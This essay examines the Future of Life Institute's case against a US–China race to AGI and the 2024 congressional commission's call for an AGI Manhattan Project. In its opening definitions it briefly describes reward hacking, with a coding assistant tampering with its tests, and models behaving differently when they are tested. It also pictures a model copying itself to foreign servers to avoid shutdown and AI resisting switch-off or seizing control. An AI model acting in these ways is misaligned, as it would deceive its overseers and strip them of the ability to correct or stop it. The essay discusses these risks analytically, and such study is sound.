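# The Future of Life Institute's case against a US–China race to AGI and an AGI Manhattan Project

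## What AGI is and why governments compete over it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The leading American AI companies are trying to build it, and many politicians in Washington see this as a race that either the United States or China will win. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, replied that this would be a "suicide race". The disagreement is largely about what AGI would do once somebody had it.

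### The vocabulary

A single system that could do the work of both a solicitor and a structural engineer, and learn a new trade on request, would be a good candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the term to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s.

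There is no agreed test for AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. The lack of an agreed test is a problem for anyone who wants to win a race to AGI, because the two sides might disagree about whether it was over. A few researchers already say that AGI has arrived. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts have shortened quickly in recent years.

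Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI would qualify if, for example, it could design in an afternoon a drug that the world's pharmacologists could not have found in a decade, and could do as well in every other field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what its makers, or humanity, want. The classic example of failure is the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water as instructed until the house floods. Developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, a training method in which they score a system's behaviour and adjust the system towards whatever scores well. Because the score is only a proxy for what they want, a programming assistant rewarded when its code passes a set of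 tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good code. Even good behaviour does not show which goals a system has, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. Frontier systems, the most capable of their time, can also often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes testing less reliable.

The danger does not require malice. Stephen Hawking compared it to a hydroelectric project whose engineer floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

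Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might decide to switch off a model and discover that it has already copied itself to servers in another country. A misaligned system that its makers can still retrain or turn off is defective, but they have not lost control of it. The fear about superintelligence is that a misaligned system would also escape control, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had, and it might be clever enough to prevent that.

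### Why a small lead looks valuable

AI research is cognitive work, so a system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks can do AI research. A company that owned such a system could run many copies at once. Those copies might find better training methods, which would produce more capable systems, which would do better research. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues point out that the loop could extend beyond software, since AI could also help design chips and chip factories, and that each success draws in more investment.

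A simple calculation shows why a head start is appealing. Suppose country A is four months ahead of country B, and AI triples the speed of AI research once it passes a certain level of ability. In the four months between A reaching that level and B reaching it, A makes as much progress as it would have made in twelve months at the old rate. B is still four months behind by the calendar, but the gap between the two countries' best systems has tripled. If research then speeds up again, the gap grows again, even if B stays only four months behind.

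The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that research can triple in speed without a tripling in the supply of chips. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Adding a thousand AI researchers would therefore help little if they all had to share the same chips. As of April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in AI research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. The calculation also ignores how quickly rivals can copy an advance. After OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several rivals had their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. Spying could help rivals catch up even faster.

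Still, a government can worry about an intelligence explosion without being sure one will happen. The resulting lead might give one state a decisive advantage, large enough to dominate all others. Some strategists fear that the leader could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Even a defence ministry that finds Fearon persuasive may not want to risk the country's security on his being right.

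The institute accepts the feedback loop too. In its reply to the commission, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argued that any system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could improve itself "at a terrifying rate". Advocates of a race conclude from this that their own country should build such a system first, while Tegmark concludes that nobody could control the result.

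### The institute and the commission

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It describes itself as the world's "oldest and largest AI think tank", but it behaves at least as much like a campaign group. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In September 2026 it called for pressure on the companies to limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) and co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers urged negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

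Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate and the House of Representatives each appoint three of its twelve members, so neither party controls it. Every year it reports to Congress on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and recommends laws and other measures. Congress does not have to act on these recommendations, and the commission cannot spend money on a project or order any agency to start one, so its call for an AGI programme was only advice.

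### How far apart the two countries are

In late 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models are American, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the best American models.

Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones vary depending on who is measuring. The most useful measure is probably Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single scale. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of that scale from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

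For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which stay on their owners' computers. The open models lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. This also roughly compares China with the US, since the highest-scoring open model in the data was Chinese. That model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, scored about 152 in April, against 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with overlapping margins of error. The drop from seven months to four does not show that China is catching up, because the two figures measure different things. Edwards and Emberson noted in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the lag of open models behind closed ones had grown slightly, from three months.

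Then, on 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. K3 did beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see on a screen. But The Decoder reported that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks before K3, had also scored 158, which suggests a lag of about three months. The real lag was probably longer. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that the model did better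 on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

Other measurements differ more sharply. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran private tests on DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, and placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, The Decoder reported. Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that spring that the gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), with the top American model just 2.7% ahead. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in test scores can represent a lag of several months. Epoch AI's four-month lag, for example, corresponds to only about 5% of the leading model's score. The Stanford figure measures the difference in scores, not how long a Chinese company would need to close it. The evidence from 2026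 suggests a lag of four to eight months.

The lag may well grow over the winter. American companies have far more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot lost that access completely, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases,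 instead of the current six months.

### The race as a description and as advice

Race framing means describing American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side must win. It implies advice, even though it sounds like a plain report of the facts in the last few paragraphs. Telling a country that its rival is four months behind, for example, suggests that it should not slow down.

Claims about an AI race usually come with policy advice. Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has asked for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In July 2026, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and urged tighter export controls, according to *US hardens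 AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Such controls would also hamper Anthropic's competitors. That does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to check the claim about the gap separately from the case for export controls.

Fear of a foreign rival shaped US spending on AI before the rivalry with China. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration put about a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would come to dominate AI. AI Now says the programme failed even by its own goals. It also argues that people who warn that AI could be catastrophically powerful make it sound like something America must not let China have first, a charge that should trouble the Future of Life Institute.

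The same lag can support the opposite advice. If China is four months behind, the United States might have four months to spare for safety work. This is uncertain because the current lag only shows how far behind China is while both countries press ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's ability is home-grown and how much comes from distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. If China relies mostly on copying American models, it cannot get far ahead of them.

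The word "race" also implies that both countries have the same goal, but Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Even if China does want AGI and the United States could stay ahead by moving as fast as possible, that would be a reason to race only if the country that reached AGI first ended up better off.

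## The congressional commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission assumed that the first country to reach AGI would be better off. On 19 November 2024 it sent Congress its annual report, which made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first of those ten was a crash programme to build AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, according to the commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations*.

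### The recommendation

The AGI recommendation is only about 130 words. It appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's report. The chapter also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

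The commission asked for two measures. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to start a data centre that will take three years to build. Congress would also tell the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project would get what it needed before anyone else.

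The commission gave no budget and named no agency to run the programme. It did not say whether the work would be secret, who would own the finished system, or what tests the system would have to pass before anyone used it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the project, told Axios in February 2025 that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies. "We sort of left that to the executive branch," he added. Advisory bodies often leave details to others, but the recommendation also contains nothing about safety, which is more than a detail in a plan to build something cleverer than the sharpest human minds.

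### What a DX rating does

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the US government require American companies to fill its orders before those of commercial customers. An agency places a "rated" order, and a company that normally sells the item must accept the order if it can deliver on time. Most military contracts carry a DO rating. A DX rating, which only the secretary of defense can approve, puts an order ahead of both DO and unrated orders. The company has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order. It must also pass the rating on to its own American suppliers, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) Fact Sheet* (2026).

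Suppose a factory can make twenty large transformers this year and has sold them all, fifteen to electricity companies and five to the Navy under a DO rating. The AGI project then orders eight with a DX rating. The factory has to make those eight first and the Navy's five second, so the electricity companies get seven instead of fifteen.

A DX rating changes who gets scarce goods but does not directly increase the supply. It also has little force abroad, which is a serious limitation for AI. The commission noted in the same chapter that American companies such as Nvidia design the most advanced chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. The government could use the rating to get its orders filled before those of Nvidia's other customers, but not to make TSMC produce more chips.

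A DX rating is valuable because few programmes have it. In December 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) listed sixteen, including the Trident and Minuteman III nuclear missiles, the B-2 bomber and the president's aircraft. Three are identified only by number, and none of the others is an AI programme. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon once removed the rating from more than a dozen weapons and kept it for seven, so that the most pressing needs came first. The commission instead proposed giving it to an "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could include chips, servers, cooling equipment, power lines and much else. If all of that had top priority, the rating would be worth less to both the AGI project and the Trident missile.

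### The commissioners' reasons

Kuiken, a former Senate aide, argued that America had to be the "first mover". At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), he said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, similarly told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Tong also reported, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that Helberg saw energy as a bottleneck and thought the government could help by making data centre permits easier to get.

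Kuiken's argument depends on the advantage being "perpetual", but being first often gives only a temporary advantage. Sony, a Japanese company, sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, yet by 2023 Chinese companies made 77% of the world's battery cathodes and 92% of its anodes, according to figures the commission gave later in the same chapter that recommends racing to AGI. China gained this lead through subsidies, cheap production and control of raw materials. AGI might be different if it set off an intelligence explosion, but neither Kuiken nor Helberg made that argument in these interviews. It would also have raised the question of whether anyone could control a system improving so quickly.

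When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, he replied that most people "would rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" to confront and discuss. His reply mainly addressed who should control AGI. Axios had asked whether people might lose control of it altogether, in which case a preference for American democracy would not help much. In the same interview, Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and that he worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

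In his most interesting argument, Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This has some merit, since large projects take years and a government that waits for proof may start too late. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just startled Washington with a model much closer to the American ones than many people had expected. But the argument treats both evidence of a Chinese AGI programme and a lack of evidence as reasons to race, so the evidence has no bearing on the decision.

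### Lovely's critique

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a long critique, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day the report came out. He argued that the commission had offered no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that America build it. Reuters had nevertheless printed Helberg's remark unchallenged, in a short article that far more people would read.

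Lovely's main charge holds up. The chapter has more than twenty pages on AI, and AGI does not come up in any of them. They do contain plenty of evidence that China wants to be good at AI. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030, and in 2024 its premier announced an "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy. One estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion over ten years. None of this shows that China was trying to build a machine that could do every kind of intellectual work. Lovely observed that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion by 2030, which was only a little above an ordinary market forecast for China and below the one for the United States. That would be a strangely modest target for a country that expected to have AGI. (There is better evidence about China's aims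 from outside the report, and it comes later.)

The chapter also contains much evidence that China was behind. The commission concluded that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cited engineers who said Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind and Alibaba's chairman, who said two years. Some analysts thought the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by June 2024, but the commission noted that American companies were about to release better ones. It added that Chinese developers relied heavily on American open models and that strict censorship could hold Chinese chatbots back.

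The commissioners may have known something they could not publish. They received classified briefings and can put what they learn into a classified annex. But Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies suggests that he, at least, was not relying on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

Lovely also thought that the commission was out of its depth technically. He is mostly right about this too:

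- The commission referred to "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3". There has never been a ChatGPT-3. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and it launched with a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely found the error "multiple times", and it is there at least once in the AI section.
- The commission compared Chinese models with "ChatGPT and GPT-4" as if both were models. This is a common slip, but a confusing one when the subject is which country's models are better.
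- It described OpenAI as "a closed model". OpenAI is a company.
- It wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". Such models produce text and images, and they do not transmit algorithms into anything. Lovely suspected a garbled paraphrase of a definition by the consulting firm McKinsey.

Lovely also made a mistake when he wrote that the report has 344 endnotes, since this chapter alone has 626. None of the commission's mistakes affects its conclusions about chips or computing power, but the problem with its definition of AGI matters more. Lovely pointed out that a system "as good as" people does not "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so it would meet one half of the definition and fail the other, which is closer to superintelligence. If Congress had funded the programme, the contractors could have claimed success years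 before the government agreed, or gone on to build something far more dangerous than AGI on the grounds that they had not finished. The wording seems to have caused trouble from the start, as both The Washington Times and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds.

Lovely compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. By then the claim had helped John F. Kennedy win an election and justify a military build-up. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken's remarks to Axios three months later are the nearest thing to a reply from the commission.

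### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Kuiken told Axios that it was a matter of "contracts with industry", as the Apollo programme was. This is partly true, since the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. Under the commission's proposal, the government would have been a large customer of companies such as OpenAI or Google, which have other customers and shareholders to please. Nothing in the recommendation would have made the resulting AGI public property. It would have needed at least a provision for that if Kuiken wanted the US government to have "this capability".

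The atomic bomb also needed government money, because no company was going to build one as a commercial venture. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former head of AI at the Defense Department, estimate that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or $100 billion in today's terms. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested more than three times as much in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. A government programme might make these companies move faster, but they were already investing in AI without one.

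The physicists of the Manhattan Project also knew what they had to make, and their test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed clearly that they had made it. A race to AGI has no such clear end point. Chessen and Martell think it is a mistake to imagine AGI as a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be more like electricity, useful in thousands of ways, so the country that puts it to most use will do best. If they are right, finishing first matters much less than the commission supposed. But electricity does not improve itself, so the comparison fails if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence.

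The wartime project was secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. The commission's programme would also have been hard to keep secret, because AI companies already copy one another quickly. Chessen and Martell add that secrecy would make the public distrust AI. They give the example of nuclear power, which they say has killed eleven people in the United States in seventy years but is still associated with the bomb.

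The original Manhattan Project began as a race against a rival that turned out to be far behind. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the physicists who urged America to build a bomb had good reason to fear that Germany would get there first. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research continued on a small scale without ever producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans learnt how little Germany had achieved only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because there was no longer a German bomb to deter. The rest carried on, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had never come close to making one.

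Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely added to the end of the article, says that by this stage the need to beat Hitler to the bomb was "an outright propaganda lie". That is unfair to the scientists of 1942, who could not have known. A defender of the commission could say that they were right to race, because losing to Hitler would have been so disastrous. But the Manhattan Project hardly slowed down after it lost its original purpose, which counts against any plan to start a race now and call it off if the rival turns out not to be racing.

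Gwern also asks what America would do after winning. If it had AGI a year before China, it could try to cripple Chinese AI projects by hacking them, lobby the United Nations for a ban, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China caught up. The commission did not choose any of these options or suggest another. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

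Finally, AGI might escape its owners' control in a way that a bomb cannot. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they were able to calculate that it would not. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for AGI, and this is the core of the Future of Life Institute's objection to the proposal. Edmon Begoli is working on the problem at Oak Ridge, a Tennessee laboratory that grew out of the Manhattan Project, where he runs the centre for AI security. He told The Washington Times that he feared a system so good at its job that "it can hurt us because it's misaligned".

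### The Apollo programme as an alternative

Lovely repeated an X user's remark that the commission's failure to ask for an "Apollo Project" was telling. Chessen and Martell argue for one. Apollo cost about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, but civilians ran it in public, and it paid for scholarships and for technology with many uses. Their version for AGI would help small businesses adopt AI, pay for research into methods that companies neglect, test systems for safety and build more power stations. It would also include diplomacy with China, since they fear that a secret military project would provoke the militarised race that America should want to avoid. They are also not sure that America would win such a race. AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and China plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

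Chessen and Martell's programme is more attractive than the commission's, and it at least includes safety. But it is not much like Apollo, which spent most of its money on one goal, landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before 1970. Their programme is a broad industrial policy, and it still ends in AGI. Running it in the open might make people trust it more, but that trust is useful only if the developers have learned how to control what they are building.

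### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not set up the programme. According to Axios, the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the new administration in February 2025, but Congress was busy with the budget. The administration did act on Helberg's smaller suggestion in July 2025, when Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The order helps companies build computing power for any purpose, but it does not give the government its own AGI.

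The commission has since taken up other technologies. In its 2025 report, it called for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. This aim is much narrower than AGI, because quantum computers suit particular kinds of calculation, such as breaking codes. In April 2026, the commission held a hearing on China's use of data, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026). By then, only five of the twelve commissioners who had approved the AGI recommendation were still members, but Schriver had become chair and Kuiken, who came up with the recommendation, vice chair.

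The closest thing to a federal Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and assigned it to the Department of Energy, which runs Oak Ridge and the other national laboratories. The department is to connect its supercomputers to the government's huge scientific datasets, train AI models on that data, and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

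Despite the comparison, this project applies AI to scientific fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The order does not set AGI as a goal, and the department could achieve all its goals without anyone building AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed up as partners, but they develop their most powerful models separately and with their own money. The mission could still bring AGI closer by accident, because it is also meant to speed up the design of computer chips.

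## The institute's argument that the race is a suicide race

The Future of Life Institute answered the commission within a day. Max Tegmark could respond so quickly because he had made most of the argument a month earlier in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay he published in October 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers. The essay attacks the entente strategy, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently defended. Under this strategy, democracies would gain and keep a lead in powerful AI, then offer other countries the technology's benefits on certain conditions. "Hopium" is slang for false hope, in this case the hope that people will be able to control AGI.

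Tegmark's statement of 20 November applies the same argument to the commission's proposal, in angrier language. At only about 400 words, it has more conclusions than reasons, so the essay is the better guide to his thinking. Of his two opponents, Amodei accepts that AI smarter than people could take over but expects his own side to keep control of it, while the commission had not mentioned the possibility of a takeover.

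### Arms races and suicide races

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides "lose massively" as soon as either finishes. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for each country's outcome.

| Outcome | Arms race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States finishes first | US +10, China −10 | US −100, China −100 |
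| China finishes first | US −10, China +10 | US −100, China −100 |
| Neither finishes | US 0, China 0 | US 0, China 0 |

In the arms race, the United States gains 10 by finishing first and loses 10 by finishing second, so it has good reason to hurry. In the suicide race, it loses 100 whichever country finishes, so hurrying doesn't help, and it avoids the loss only if neither country finishes. Tegmark takes his moral, "the only winning move is not to play", from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer reaches that conclusion.

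His definition of an arms race is rather loose. The winner could be better off than the loser but still worse off than if neither country had raced, for instance because both spent a fortune on it. Proving that the race to AGI is not a suicide race would therefore not be enough to show that it is worth running.

### The premises

Tegmark does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

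1. If the United States races to AGI, China will race too.
2. Racing makes both countries cut corners on safety.
3. AGI will arrive before anyone can control it.
4. AGI that nobody controls ruins the winner as well as the loser.
5. AI that people can control offers most of the benefits anyway.

Therefore the United States should not race to AGI, out of national self-interest alone.

The institute's conclusion depends mainly on the claims that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it and that it would then ruin its makers. If both are true, building AGI would be a mistake for the United States even if China had no interest in it.

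Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before people learn to control it. He mentions forecasts of AGI by 2027, but his argument works just as well for 2045 if learning to control it takes until 2060. He gives several reasons for expecting this order. Companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers do not know how to measure a language model's goals, or even how to define them. The first AGI will probably be a hybrid, with a language model connected to a memory, databases and other software, and Tegmark thinks that research on controlling hybrids has barely begun. The leading companies also spend much less on control than on making their systems more capable.

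He then challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He adds that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AGI to be under control and so would have every reason to share the plan. But a company might keep a plan secret because the plan revealed how to build a better model, or because the company did not expect to lose.

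The claim that uncontrolled AGI would ruin the winner rests on an idea that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expressed in 1951. He said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Tegmark concludes that an American AGI would probably overthrow the US government along with every other human authority. A few people agree with this prediction but do not object to the outcome. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked why the smartest should not become powerful. That view has little bearing on an argument about national interest, since no government is likely to think its own overthrow is good for the country.

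The conclusion could still hold if the other three premises failed. If China did not race, the United States could still ruin itself on its own, and it would have lost its main reason to hurry. If both countries took great care over safety, control might still be harder to achieve than AGI. And if AGI were certain to end in disaster, it would be a bad idea even without any benefits from controllable AI.

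These premises matter more if disaster is merely possible. If the risk is 5%, for example, it matters whether a race would raise it to 20%, and whether AGI could cure diseases that more limited systems could not. Tegmark believes that controllable AI, which he calls "tool AI", could deliver nearly all the benefits people hope for, so he thinks waiting a couple of decades for AGI would sacrifice little.

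The argument also has a gap. It gives the United States a reason not to build AGI, but an uncontrolled Chinese AGI would be just as ruinous. American restraint would buy some time, because the United States is ahead, but it would prevent the disaster only if China held back too. Tegmark expects China to hold back because the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want to hand power to a machine any more than Washington does.

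### The claim of a scientific consensus

In his statement, Tegmark wrote that the "world's pre-eminent AI experts agree" that nobody can predict or control a system that is better than humans at general problem-solving. He also said that presenting AGI as good for national security "flies in the face of scientific consensus". As evidence, he cited a one-sentence warning from 2023. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and many leading researchers, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say that AGI was uncontrollable, and the three company heads went on trying to build it.

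*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of what researchers think. It reports the 2023 survey that also produced the 2047 forecast for AI that outperforms people. Respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

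Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. A disaster caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, so the respondents were evidently not working from precise calculations. But under either wording, the typical researcher thought disaster unlikely. About two-thirds of respondents also thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

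Famous researchers disagree even more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list of estimates of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk at 0%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied such risks for longer than almost anyone, puts it above 95%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, puts it at 50%. Tegmark quotes Hinton in his statement as saying that AIs smarter than people "will take control", which is much more certain than Hinton's own estimate.

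Tegmark may well be right that there is a consensus that nobody knows how to control AGI today. Grace and colleagues' questions about extinction did not measure how many respondents believed this, and a researcher who does can still put the risk at 5% because somebody may find a way in time. But there was no consensus in 2023 that the problem would remain unsolved, which Tegmark would need to support his claim that an uncontrollable superintelligence is the "almost inevitable result" of a race.

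AI has advanced a long way since the survey, and researchers may be more worried now. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. That figure is probably high in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

Tegmark did not need a consensus to make his case. He points out in the essay that American regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. The researchers' median of 5% is 50,000 times as high. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for a single year and the other is for all time, but no regulator would license a reactor with a one in twenty chance of killing everybody. Tegmark could have said that most experts think the outcome will probably be fine but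 that the risk is still intolerable, which would have been less stirring but easier to defend.

### The accusation of fraud

Tegmark also accused the report of "committing scientific fraud by suggesting AGI is almost certainly controllable". The report does not say this, and its chapter on emerging technologies neither estimates how likely people are to control AGI nor claims that they could. At most, the commission took control for granted when it wrote of "acquiring" an AGI "capability", as if AGI were ordinary military equipment.

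The commission discusses how AI could go wrong in China's military, but not whether an American AGI might have worse faults. It warns that without data from real wars, AI models could give China's commanders false assessments, and that using them in military decisions could speed up a crisis. A box in the chapter covers China's part in international talks on AI safety, including a meeting with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. The commission treats these talks mainly as a test of whether China would accept limits on military AI.

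Fraud means deliberate deception, and Tegmark offers no evidence of that. His remark that the report seemed to have had little input from AI experts weakens the charge, because people who have not consulted experts are more likely to be ignorant than dishonest. The commission held a hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, but the witnesses it quotes in the chapter discuss matters such as Chinese investment, online propaganda and quantum computing, not how to control AGI. Leaving safety out of the recommendation was negligent, and Tegmark could have said so without accusing anyone of fraud.

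### Objections from readers

The essay drew dozens of comments on LessWrong, many from people who share Tegmark's fears. One reader wrote that the only winning move is "agreement", rather than not playing, because if one country stops and the other continues, somebody still builds AGI. The same reader thought that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had failed miserably, so the world would also need a better way of making them.

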